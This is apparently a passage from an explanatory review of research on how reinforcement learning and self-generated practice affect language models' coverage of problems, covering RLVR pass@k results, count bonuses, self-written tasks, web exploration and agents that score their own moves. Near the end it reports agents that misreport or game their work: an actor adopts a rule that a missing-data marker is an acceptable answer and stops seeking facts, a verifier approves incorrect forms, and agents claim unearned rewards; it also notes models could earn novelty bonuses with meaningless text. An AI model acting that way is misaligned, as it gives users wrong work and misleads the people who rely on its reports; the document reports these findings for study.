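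The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the untrained ones overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent with one attempt, but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

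A test with two problems can reproduce this pattern. Suppose an untrained model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.02, and training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from almost 100 per cent to 50. The untrained model scores higher when each model gets seven or more attempts per problem.

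To check whether the untrained models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At least one answer contained valid reasoning for 24 of the untrained model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Lucky guesses therefore do not seem to explain the result on GSM8K, although the check on AIME covered only a handful of problems.

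They also tried several ways to preserve coverage. Writing 32 answers per training problem instead of eight helped slightly, as did making the trained model's output as random as the untrained model's, but in both cases the untrained model still scored higher at large k. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Six training algorithms gave broadly similar results.

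Yue and colleagues conclude from this evidence that the untrained model limits what current RLVR can achieve. The untrained model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although this comparison used only two problems. A model trained instead by distillation, which uses the written reasoning of a stronger model, outperformed its untrained version at every k.

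The crossing curves are good evidence that training made some correct answers rarer. They are weaker evidence that the models learned nothing new, because larger losses on some problems could hide gains on others.

### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for such hidden gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 rounds, with eight answers per problem in each round. During training, the model became able to solve some test problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, most of them early on, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

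Part of this movement must be chance. A problem that the model solves with probability 0.001 per attempt has a 77 per cent chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts. It then has a 23 per cent chance of being solved in the next 256, even if the model has not changed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that all of a problem's successes would fall in the later set by chance. This is 50 per cent for one success but about 3 per cent for five, so only problems with several later successes are good evidence that the model has improved.

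They trace the losses to how standard training divides its effort among problems. The rate at which pass@k rises with p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. At k = 256, this rate falls from 256 at p = 0 to about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. Once a model solves a problem about once in eight attempts, more practice can raise pass@1 but has almost no effect on that problem's pass@256. It can also reduce the variety of the model's answers, which may harm its chances on harder problems. By the end of their run, the model solved 64 per cent of the training problems at least seven times in eight, up from 16 per cent. Between rounds 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

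A model trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts reached a higher pass@256 than the untrained model on difficult benchmarks. GRPO compares each answer with the group average, so it would have learned nothing from groups in which every answer was wrong. This version instead penalised every wrong answer. The penalty moves probability from the wrong answers the model has just written to all other outputs, including any correct answers.

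This does not prove that the model found solutions it could not have written before. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 66 per cent chance of failing all eight attempts, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256. The experiment probably included many such problems.

Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating or BBG, also uses problems with a few successes. A problem with no successes gets about three times the weight of a problem with one, and a problem with four or more gets no weight. The table compares BBG with GRPO on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

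| Test | Attempts | Untrained | GRPO | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

BBG was slightly less accurate with one attempt but avoided GRPO's loss with 256. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so GRPO's loss there was two problems and BBG's gain was three. Each method was also trained only once, and every run used the same 7-billion-parameter model.

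*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the untrained model rarely solves. A model may settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one. The paper proposes a remedy that protects these rare solutions, but does not claim that the remedy finds solutions the untrained model lacked.

Cai and colleagues did extend coverage, with help from a stronger model. They sampled each problem 256 times to find the ones at the edge of a model's ability. They then trained the model on the stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, and then with GRPO. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics tests was 9.8 points higher than before training, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits the earlier result on distillation, but a closed system would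 have no stronger model to provide the solutions.

### Whether sharper skills count as new ones

Liu and colleagues argue the opposite of Yue and colleagues. Their method, ProRL, trains a model for longer than usual. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), which reviews the dispute, they hold that this longer training lets the model solve a wider range of problems and keeps it ahead of the untrained model.

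*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how a model could solve new problems by improving skills it already has. Suppose a solution has 40 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7. Its chance of getting all of them right is 0.7⁴⁰, or about one in 1.6 million, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the probability per step to 0.95, the model solves the long problem about 13 per cent of the time, even though none of the steps is new.

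On this account, the dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Someone who only tests whether the model can solve long problems would count this as one. The gain would also appear in pass@256, so the falling curves that Yue and colleagues found suggest that such gains were smaller than the losses in their experiments.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model made little progress on artificial programming tasks for a long time and then improved abruptly. The same happened with a model from another family and with programs that simulate bouncing balls. The paper interprets these sudden improvements as the discovery of new procedures.

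The shape of the curve alone cannot show that. If a model's odds of success start at one in a million and grow by half with each round of training, its success rate stays below 1 per cent for about 22 rounds and passes 50 per cent about 12 rounds later. So steady reinforcement of a rare success would also look like a long plateau followed by a sudden jump.

According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the outcome of training may depend on how many groups of answers contain a success. In a small artificial world, a model had to learn to switch to another action after its own failures. When too few groups were likely to contain a success with the new action, training only strengthened the model's existing habits. When the number was above a threshold, the model learned the action and applied it across different rules. Successes on one rule helped with the others, so the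 threshold applied to the total across all rules.

The training run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues produced 150,000 groups of eight answers (7,500 problems for 20 rounds). If every problem required the same new step and the model found it once in 1,000 attempts, about 1,200 groups would contain a success. If the model found it once in a million attempts, about one group would. The threshold comes from one artificial world and one family of algorithms. It predicted results for training settings within the range already tested, but not outside it.

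The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on what the model learned beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pre-trained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the models were first trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only made them more reliable. The paper suggests that these models had little left to discover because they had already seen the solutions.

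Other work from 2026 supports the view that RLVR mostly concentrates existing abilities. In a very small experiment, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that a trained version of Qwen3-14B scored 2.1 points higher than the untrained model with one attempt but lower with 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and concluded that training changed which answers the models gave without reshaping how they represented arithmetic errors.

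Together, these results make it likely that standard RLVR often reduces coverage at large k. They do not support the stronger claim that it can never help a model solve new problems. Most of the models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and larger models trained for longer might behave differently.

### Falling diversity

A model also loses variety when it trains only on its correct answers. Zeng and colleagues ran nine rounds of the loop on Mistral-7B, with 32 answers to each problem in every round. Diversity, measured as the share of different equations among all the correct answers, fell sharply, while one-attempt accuracy rose by less each round. Sets of 32 answers that included several different correct ones became more common at first, then less common.

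The model's correct answers became increasingly alike when the checker looked only at the final result, but not when a second model also scored each step of the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the step scores selected good reasoning in several forms, whereas checking the result alone favoured the most common way of reaching the answer.

B-STaR adjusts how random the model's answers are and how high an answer must score to enter the training data. It adjusts both settings in each round to get enough good answers without admitting many bad ones. Selecting only two answers, both correct, would give the model little to learn from, while selecting 64 answers, 16 of them correct, would give it more but include 48 mistakes. With these adjustments, pass@32 rose during training without any notable decline.

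A model can also lose variety when training uses no reward. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described *model collapse*, in which each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output and rare content gradually disappears. Chance alone can cause this. Suppose 1 per cent of the problems in a large collection are combinatorics, and each generation trains on 100 problems generated by its predecessor in the same proportions as the predecessor's own training data. The first sample can easily contain no combinatorics, and once the topic is missing, no later generation can recover it. After ten generations, the chance that combinatorics has vanished is above 80 per cent.

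Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this result depends on throwing the original data away. They found that errors stop building up if each generation's output is added to the original data. In the example, a combinatorics problem in the first sample would then stay in the collection, but its share could still shrink. If the next nine generations contained none, one problem in 100 would become one in 1,000.

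This remedy only partly works for models that learn from their own answers. A developer can keep the original problems and any solutions that people wrote, and the checker removes many of the model's mistakes. But a checker that accepts every correct answer doesn't keep rare approaches in the data. If the model writes 99 correct algebraic solutions and one correct geometric one, it trains mostly on algebra.

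### A count bonus for reasoning

One way to keep a model trying rare approaches is to reward them, as count bonuses had done for game-playing agents since 2016. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, adapted the idea to language models in a method called MERCI. When a language model writes an answer, the next state is always the text so far plus the new token, so the uncertainty is about which states lead to a reward. MERCI therefore treats rarely visited text as a sign of uncertainty about the reward.

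Exact repeats are as rare in long texts as on game screens, so the method estimates counts from the model's internal features:

1. For each visit to a state, the program tosses 20 virtual coins and records +1 or −1 for each.
2. A second network learns to predict these results from the state's features. The tosses are random, so the best it can do is predict their average for similar states.
3. After one visit, the average is +1 or −1 and its square is 1. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n. The program averages the squares over the 20 coins to estimate how new the state is.
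4. It combines the estimates along an answer, takes the square root and adds the result to the answer's advantage, up to a limit.

The order matters when computing the bonus, because adding the variances before taking the square root gives a smaller result than taking the square root at each step and then adding. If each of 100 steps has a variance of 1, the total variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. Adding a bonus of 1 for each step would give 100, which would encourage the model to write long answers just to increase the bonus.

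The noisy television problem also affects language models. Without safeguards, a model could earn the bonus with rare characters, meaningless repetition or irrelevant code. MERCI keeps only the highest estimates within each answer, discards isolated peaks and ignores text unrelated to the problem. These filters depend on the designer's judgement of what is irrelevant. In the mathematics tests, for example, they excluded Python code because the model could not run it.

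Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on others. They also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write database queries, using a set called Bird for training and testing it on Spider, a set it had not been trained on. In the table, "best guess" means the single answer the model produces when it always picks its most likely next token.

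| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with MERCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 256 attempts | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025, 256 attempts | 53.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Minerva, 16 attempts | 50.4% | 64.0% | 63.2% |
| Bird, 16 attempts | 75.1% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Spider, best guess | 69.0% | 74.7% | 78.0% |
| Spider, 16 attempts | 94.6% | 82.9% | 85.6% |

MERCI raised GRPO's pass@256 on both AIME tests, but only by one problem on the 2024 test and three on the 2025 test. It made little difference on Minerva or Bird. When Zhang and colleagues added the bonus to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, AIME scores also rose, by two problems on the 2024 test and one on the 2025 test.

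The mathematics results also show that the comparison with an untrained model can depend heavily on the details of the test. On MATH-500 with 16 attempts, Zhang and colleagues' untrained model scored 88.6 per cent and the GRPO model 91.8. Chen, Zheng and colleagues started from the same model and found the reverse, 90.8 per cent untrained and 88.3 after GRPO. They accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was correct, which they say helped the untrained model on every test. The two teams also used different training problems, so scoring may explain only part of the disagreement. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after training may come from the model learning to present answers in the format the checker accepts.

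Spider is the closest case to an agent facing an unfamiliar test. Training on Bird with GRPO improved the model's best guess on Spider but cut its pass@16 by 11.7 points, and adding MERCI's bonus recovered only 2.7 of those points. The model trained with the bonus is therefore preferable when only one answer is accepted, but the original model is still preferable when 16 can be checked. The bonus encouraged new ways to answer Bird's questions, but it could not add other kinds of questions. A model would have to find those elsewhere or write them itself.

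## Agents that find or invent their own tasks, from 2022

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues proposed *generalised exploration*, in which the search covers all possible training data, including tasks that nobody has written down. Using the virtual assistant as their example, they argued that most work on exploration had asked only how an agent should explore an environment that someone had already built. Training a language model to answer its problems in more varied ways has the same limit, because it does not give the model new problems. Several later systems attempt parts of generalised exploration with language models.

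### What a fixed simulator leaves out

A simulator limits what an agent can encounter, just as a dataset limits what a program trained on it can see. A novelty bonus or a curriculum changes how often and in what order the agent meets each situation. It may also lead the agent to parts of the simulator it would otherwise miss, but it cannot produce a situation that the simulator's code rules out.

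Suppose developers train the virtual assistant in a simulator with ten online shops. Even if it explores all ten thoroughly, it will collect no data about an eleventh shop whose checkout works differently.

How serious this is depends on what counts as the simulator. Jiang and colleagues note that one could number every possible environment and treat the whole collection as a single environment, in which finding a new task would be ordinary exploration. A simulator that can run any program rules out very little, but the useful programs are hard to find, since most random strings of code do not run and most programs that run are of no interest.

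### The bootstrap problem

Collecting data from real use may not solve this, even though real users visit the eleventh shop, because an agent that learns from its own use also influences what it sees. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the assistant finds good deals on Amazon, so it goes there often. Its developers retrain it on the pages it visited, which makes it better at using Amazon, and eventually it visits no other site.

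An example with invented figures shows how the assistant gets stuck. Suppose it saves £8 per order on Amazon and £5 at a rival whose site it handles badly. With practice, it would save £10 on Amazon and £15 at the rival. It starts with Amazon because it saves more there, and practice soon raises that saving to £10. It gathers no data from the rival, so it would still save only £5 there. From then on, each week's data look like the last week's, and retraining produces the same model again.

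Jiang and colleagues call this the *bootstrap problem*. They take its definition from research on performative prediction, which studies models whose predictions change the data they are about. If D(θ) is the data that a model with parameters θ brings about, the model is stuck when

θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ*)

No other model would then fit the data produced by the agent's actions better. Its training loss may be very low, which makes the problem hard to notice from that data alone.

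Ordinary exploration, such as occasionally ordering from the rival, can free the assistant, as it freed the waiting robot. Jiang and colleagues accept that such methods may be enough when the options are fixed, but they object that the best policy for a fixed set of options is also a fixed point. An assistant that has mastered all the shops in its data has nothing left to learn from them, and it will not find out about a shop that opens next month.

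Their remedy is *active collection*, deliberately gathering new data where the model is weak. The developers could save conversations in which users ignored the assistant's answer, identify websites where it often gets lost, and pay people to demonstrate tasks there. They could then add what they learn to the simulator. This differs from active learning, in which a program picks the most useful examples from an existing collection.

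Active collection depends on developers noticing the weakness. If users learn that the assistant cannot book trains, they may stop asking, and the failures will stop appearing in the record. A developer who looked only at failed conversations would then conclude that the problem had been fixed.

### A score for possible tasks

An agent that can write programs could also invent tasks. Jiang and colleagues propose a score for choosing among them:

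score = learning potential + α × distance from tasks already found − β × distance from seed tasks

The first term, learning potential, is high when the agent has room to improve on a task, can learn it efficiently, and would learn nothing from it that conflicts with its other tasks. The second term rewards variety. The third, called *grounding*, keeps the search near a set of seed tasks that people have chosen, and each seed task can have its own weight.

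The following example uses invented values and sets both weights to 1.

| Possible task | Learning potential | Distance from tasks found | Distance from seeds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Amazon order | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Booking a train | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| A puzzle in an invented code | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Without grounding, the puzzle would score higher than the train, 1.6 points to 1.1. Grounding adds information about the target, because whoever chooses the seeds is guessing what the observer will ask. A good guess keeps the agent from practising useless puzzles, but if the test consists of puzzles in invented codes, the grounding term will have steered the agent away from them.

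The score does not specify how to measure learning potential or the distance between two programs, which are the hard parts. Jiang and colleagues say that they offer criteria but no specific method for meeting them.

### Language games

Schaul makes a related proposal for closed systems, which cannot collect anything from outside. He defines a *language game* as a set of rules, expressible in code, for an exchange in which one or more players read and write text and each receives a numerical score at the end. Debates, negotiations and attempts to get a guarded model to break its rules can all take this form. Each game supplies new data and feedback.

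He argues for many narrow games because a reliable scoring rule is much easier to write for a particular negotiation game than for good use of language in general. A scheduler decides which games the agent plays. No single game has to match the observer's wishes exactly, as long as a "meta-critic" can drop the games that turn out to do more harm than good. The meta-critic can judge a game after the agent has played it for a while, since spotting bad behaviour afterwards may be easier than designing a game that prevents it.

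Schaul believes that enough games could in principle solve the coverage problem. He also suggests that the agent could write new games itself, starting with variations on old ones, but concedes that this raises "second-order coverage concerns". The agent then needs a broad range of games as well as a broad range of moves within each. If it has invented 980 word puzzles and 20 negotiations, and half the observer's test is negotiation, the coverage ratio is 25 even if the agent plays every game thoroughly. There is also no clear way to score the choice of games. Schaul leaves open whether a substitute such as learning progress could keep the range of games both broad and relevant.

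A closed system also cannot learn new facts about the world. The assistant could become good at bargaining by inventing thousands of bargaining games, but it could not learn from them that a new shop had opened. It could learn this through active collection, but the system would then no longer be closed.

### Problems that a model writes for itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a closed system of this kind. A single language model writes programming problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden from the model. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits several examples.

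The model earns a reward for writing a problem as well as for solving one:

reward for writing = 1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

The writer earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds once in eight attempts and 0.5 if it succeeds half the time, although learnability is highest at that second success rate. The writer's prompt also includes some earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different.

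After pre-training, the model practised only on problems it wrote itself, and it was tested on standard programming and mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model built for coding improved its average mathematics score by about 15 points, although it had practised only on code. This is evidence that self-written tasks can help a model with other kinds of task.

However, the model's pre-training text already contained a great deal of code and mathematics written by people, so practice may have made existing skills more reliable, a possibility also raised in the dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The designers also chose Python and the three problem forms, which suit tests with exact answers but give no practice in tasks the interpreter could not mark, such as asking a user to clarify a vague request.

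### A language model as judge of what is interesting

A writer rewarded only for difficulty can go on producing dull problems, such as arithmetic exercises with ever longer numbers. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) asks a language model which tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do. The training program combines this judgement with learning progress, so the agent practises tasks that it can learn and that people would probably consider worth learning. In experiments, this worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor and colleagues, 2024), uses language models both to write whole environments in code and to judge them.

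The judge serves the same purpose as the seed tasks, but it draws on a vast body of human writing instead of a short list. One objection is that it also inherits the gaps in that writing. Suppose the judge approves 90 per cent of proposed tasks of a kind that people often write about and 1 per cent of a kind they rarely mention. If the agent proposes both kinds equally often, the rare kind makes up about 1.1 per cent of its practice. A test with equal shares of each would then have a coverage ratio of about 45.

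How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to test. The judge's preferences are a reasonable guide to a test of things people commonly want done, but a worse one if the observer, like ARC Prize, wants to know how the agent copes with something unfamiliar.

### New tasks from unfinished answers

Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, do without a problem writer. Their method, Exploratory Iteration or ExIt, turns the model's own attempts into new tasks. The model starts with ordinary problems and receives true rewards for its answers. Training then proceeds as follows:

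1. The program picks either an original problem or a stored attempt at one.
2. If it picks an attempt, the model writes a group of revised answers. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that an answer achieves, so raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 earns 0.5. A worse answer earns nothing.
3. The program measures how much the results vary within the group. It stores the attempts with the highest variance.
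4. Some of the time, the instruction asks for an answer that differs substantially from the previous one.

When answers are either right or wrong, the variance in step 3 is the same as learnability. It has the same weakness with tasks that depend on luck, and Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach used only tasks without randomness.

The full method also multiplies each answer's advantage by a measure of how unusual the answer is within its group, so unusual answers get more credit when they are good and a larger penalty when they are bad. If a new approach fails nine times before it works, the larger penalties could discourage the model from trying it again.

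The table gives scores on tasks held back from training, after several rounds of revision. "Curriculum only" means the program selects high-variance tasks without requesting revisions.

| Method | Mathematics | Using software tools | Machine learning competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.4% | 60.5% | 4.2% |
| GRPO | 18.7% | 73.5% | 48.0% |
| Curriculum only | 18.8% | 75.4% | 53.0% |
| Full ExIt | 20.4% | 76.4% | 58.6% |

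The result in the last column comes from a model trained on only three competitions and tested on three others, although it seems the most impressive. In that column, revision added slightly less with ExIt than with GRPO (8.4 against 9.1), so ExIt's lead came from better first answers. In mathematics, training rarely went beyond two revisions, yet on most of the tests the model was still correcting more answers than it spoiled after 16 revisions.

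In the tool-use tasks, choosing by variance alone made the model repeat a small number of tasks, which sharply reduced the variety in its training. Adding the model's own attempts as starting points for revision restored much of that variety. Training on related tasks can also make a hard task learnable. One competition asked entrants to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. A 7-billion-parameter model could not learn this task when trained on it alone, but it did when it trained on two other competitions at the same time.

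ExIt derives all of its new tasks from the original problems, much as Explore-Go's new starting points all lie within the training levels. ExIt can teach a model to recover from more kinds of mistake in algebra, but if the original set contains no combinatorics, the model gets no combinatorics to revise. The held-out tasks also came from the same domains as the training tasks. For tool use, the researchers split one 200-task benchmark in half so that both halves had a similar mix of software and conversation lengths.

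### Websites explored through wrong predictions

A web agent can find things to practise by looking for actions whose results it predicts wrongly. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) describes SCALE, in which one model plays three roles. The Selector looks at a screenshot and picks an action whose result the model probably cannot predict, such as clicking the site's logo. The Predictor predicts the result, and after the action is taken, the Judger compares the prediction with the new page. If the prediction was wrong, the program saves the action with a correct description and later trains the Selector and the Predictor on it. Otherwise, the program resets the page and the Selector tries another action.

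SCALE also keeps a map of the pages it has found, to stop the agent from spending all its time in one part of a site. When a page seems exhausted, the agent tries several random actions there. If the Predictor correctly predicts every result, the program marks the page as fully explored and sends the agent to an unfinished one. This check can miss errors. If the Predictor is wrong about two of a page's 20 links, clicking five different links at random has a 55 per cent chance of avoiding both.

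The selection rule could also suffer from a version of the noisy-television problem. If a banner showed a different advertisement on each visit, the agent would keep predicting it wrongly but learn nothing useful from it.

The agent explored without seeing any of the test tasks, but apparently on the same sites used in the test. The paper gives separate counts of the pages the agent found on the shopping, classified-advertisement and forum sites of VisualWebArena, the benchmark used in the main test. The set-up therefore resembles reward-free exploration, with only the goals unknown. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text.

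| Exploration before the test | Different pages found | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% |
| Random walk | 399 | 10.4% |
| SCALE without its map | 277 | 10.1% |
| SCALE | 876 | 11.6% |

Training on the agent's own exploration clearly helped, but a random walk provided more than four fifths of SCALE's gain with fewer than half as many pages. SCALE solved about 11 more of VisualWebArena's 910 tasks than the random walk did. This lead came mainly from the classified advertisements site, where SCALE solved 12.0 per cent of tasks and the random walk 7.3 per cent. The random walk did slightly better on the shopping site. The paper describes SCALE as significantly better than random exploration, which is true of the number of pages but doubtful for the number of tasks solved.

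This comparison suggests that finding more pages helps less and less when the test uses only some of them. The extra pages included footer menus and hidden tabs, which few shopping tasks probably require. Someone who asked about a shop's returns policy might benefit more.

Another experiment tested whether the data would help a different model. The researchers used GPT-4o to help turn the records of exploration on 19 real websites into more than 20,000 practice tasks and questions. They then used these to train LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which had done none of the exploring. Its success rate on the shopping tasks rose from zero to 2.1 per cent, but it still solved none of the tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent on WebVoyager after exploring for itself. Differences between the models may explain part of that gap, since LLaVA-NeXT-8B began at or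 near zero on every test.

### Practice for a request the agent has seen

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides similar work among three agents and leaves the underlying models unchanged. A curriculum agent proposes practice tasks in a piece of software, an actor attempts them by writing code, and a verifier inspects the results. The actor keeps notes on what it learns. In the first stage, it tries about eight varied projects, up to four at a time. In the second, the curriculum agent proposes harder tasks one after another until it expects no further benefit. The notes then stay fixed during the test.

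The system gets no correct answers or official scores while it practises, but in both stages the curriculum agent sees the user's request from the test and uses it to decide what to practise. If the request is to repair a damaged presentation, the agent can practise repairing presentations. This may be exactly what a user wants, but it means the target is no longer unknown. The results show how well an agent can prepare for a known request without knowing how its work will be marked.

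Practice raised the average partial score from 72.0 to 79.0 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 82 office and media tasks, and from 83.8 to 84.8 per cent on 67 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. The number of tasks the system fully completed rose from 31 to 35 on the first benchmark and from 33 to 34 on the second. Zhu and colleagues kept the pre-practice score for any task on which practice had not finished, so these averages mix practised and unpractised tasks.

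The paper emphasises that two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, overtook GPT-6 Astra in this system. On Agents' Last Exam, the system had a higher partial score than Astra even without practice, so the division of labour must account for much of that lead. But Astra completed 35 of the tasks, one more than the system with practice.

A small comparison on four OSWorld tasks suggests that broad practice should come before deep practice. The average was 74.5 per cent with broad practice followed by deep practice, 65.5 with broad practice alone and 56.5 with deep practice alone. On two of the four tasks, deep practice alone did worse than no practice. Four tasks are too few to show that this order is generally best, but the results are consistent with the idea that an agent that specialises early practises the wrong details.

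An agent that had seen the request could still practise the wrong thing. In several runs, the agent had to fill in a form, but the user had not supplied all the facts. The curriculum agent set tasks on handling documents, resolving conflicting information and making sure that the form was saved, but never one that required the actor to obtain a missing fact. The actor's notes came to include a rule that a marker for missing data was an acceptable answer, and in later attempts the actor followed this rule and did not look for the facts.

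The verifier should have caught such errors, but in the cases that Zhu and colleagues audited, it approved answers that the official marking rejected. It checked that the form was complete and saved, but not whether the entries were correct. An error that gets past the verifier can do more damage than one in a single attempt, because the system stores and reuses it.

### Games in which the agent scores its own moves

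*S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent judges its own moves correctly. The agent practises on seven text games. It sees how the game responds to each move but has to estimate the reward itself, while a program records the true reward for every move without revealing it. The agent then plays a stricter version of each game with new random starting positions.

The table shows the main difference between practice and test in each game. The last column shows how often the agent and the program agreed on whether a move earned a positive reward, averaged over seven commercial models. "Chess" here is a puzzle about keeping track of pieces on a large board, and in Nullify the player combines numbers until they cancel out.

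| Game | Practice | Test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 12 pieces | 22 pieces | 50% |
| Trust Evolution | Mostly easier opponents | All opponents equally likely | 67% |
| Minesweeper | Two extra lives | First mine ends the game | 82% |
| Nullify | Shorter expressions | Longer expressions | 83% |
| Tetris | 10 × 10 board | 8 × 8 board | 85% |
| Snake | Collisions have no effect | Collisions end the game | 88% |
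| Plants vs Zombies | 3 × 7 field | 5 × 6 field | 88% |

The higher figures are less reassuring than they look, because most moves in several of these games earn no reward. If 85 per cent of moves earn no reward, an agent that always predicted zero would agree with the program that often. On 37 per cent of moves in Chess, the agents claimed a reward they had not earned.

The agents also had to score each move as they proposed it, before seeing its result, which is harder than a judge's usual task. The figures therefore measure prediction as much as judgement, and an agent that scored its moves afterwards might do better. RSIAgent's verifier does look at the result, but it still missed some errors.

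Shi and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) between how accurately an agent scored its moves in a block of practice and the change in its test results straight afterwards. They conclude that the agent must also turn the good moves it recognises into a usable strategy. That is plausible, but they measured each test result with only three games, so random variation could have hidden a moderate relation.

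The agents could use their practice without retraining, either by keeping the full record of past games in their prompt or by writing a summary of lessons and keeping only that. Summaries led to more improvement in 25 of the 49 pairings of model and game, full records did in 21, and three were ties. Even within one game, the better method could depend on the model. In Chess, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.53 with summaries and 0.02 with full records, while Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.21 with summaries and 0.55 with full records.

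Summaries worked best when a short rule captured the lesson. In Tetris, o3-mini wrote that it should look at the next block, try different rotations and keep the surface low. In Plants vs Zombies, GPT-5.5 wrote sensible general advice about building defences early, but its test score later fell from 38.7 to 32.3. Success in that game depends on where each zombie is at a given moment, which the advice didn't cover.

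Shi and colleagues also retrained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on its own practice games over 19 rounds, using its self-assigned scores to select or correct moves. Its score in Trust Evolution rose from zero to an average of 8.7, with a best of 30. It scored zero throughout in Minesweeper, Nullify and Tetris, perhaps because it rarely played well enough in practice to produce good moves to learn from. Its score in Plants vs Zombies fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed there.

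The practice settings may explain some of these failures. In practice, a snake that hits a wall stays where it is, so the agent's data contain no fatal collisions, although the agent must avoid them in the test. Shi and colleagues list such a mismatch as one possible cause of the fall in Plants vs Zombies, along with overfitting and unreliable self-assigned scores. Their experiment cannot distinguish these causes. Retraining the model on the same games with the true rewards would show how much of the loss came from its own scoring.
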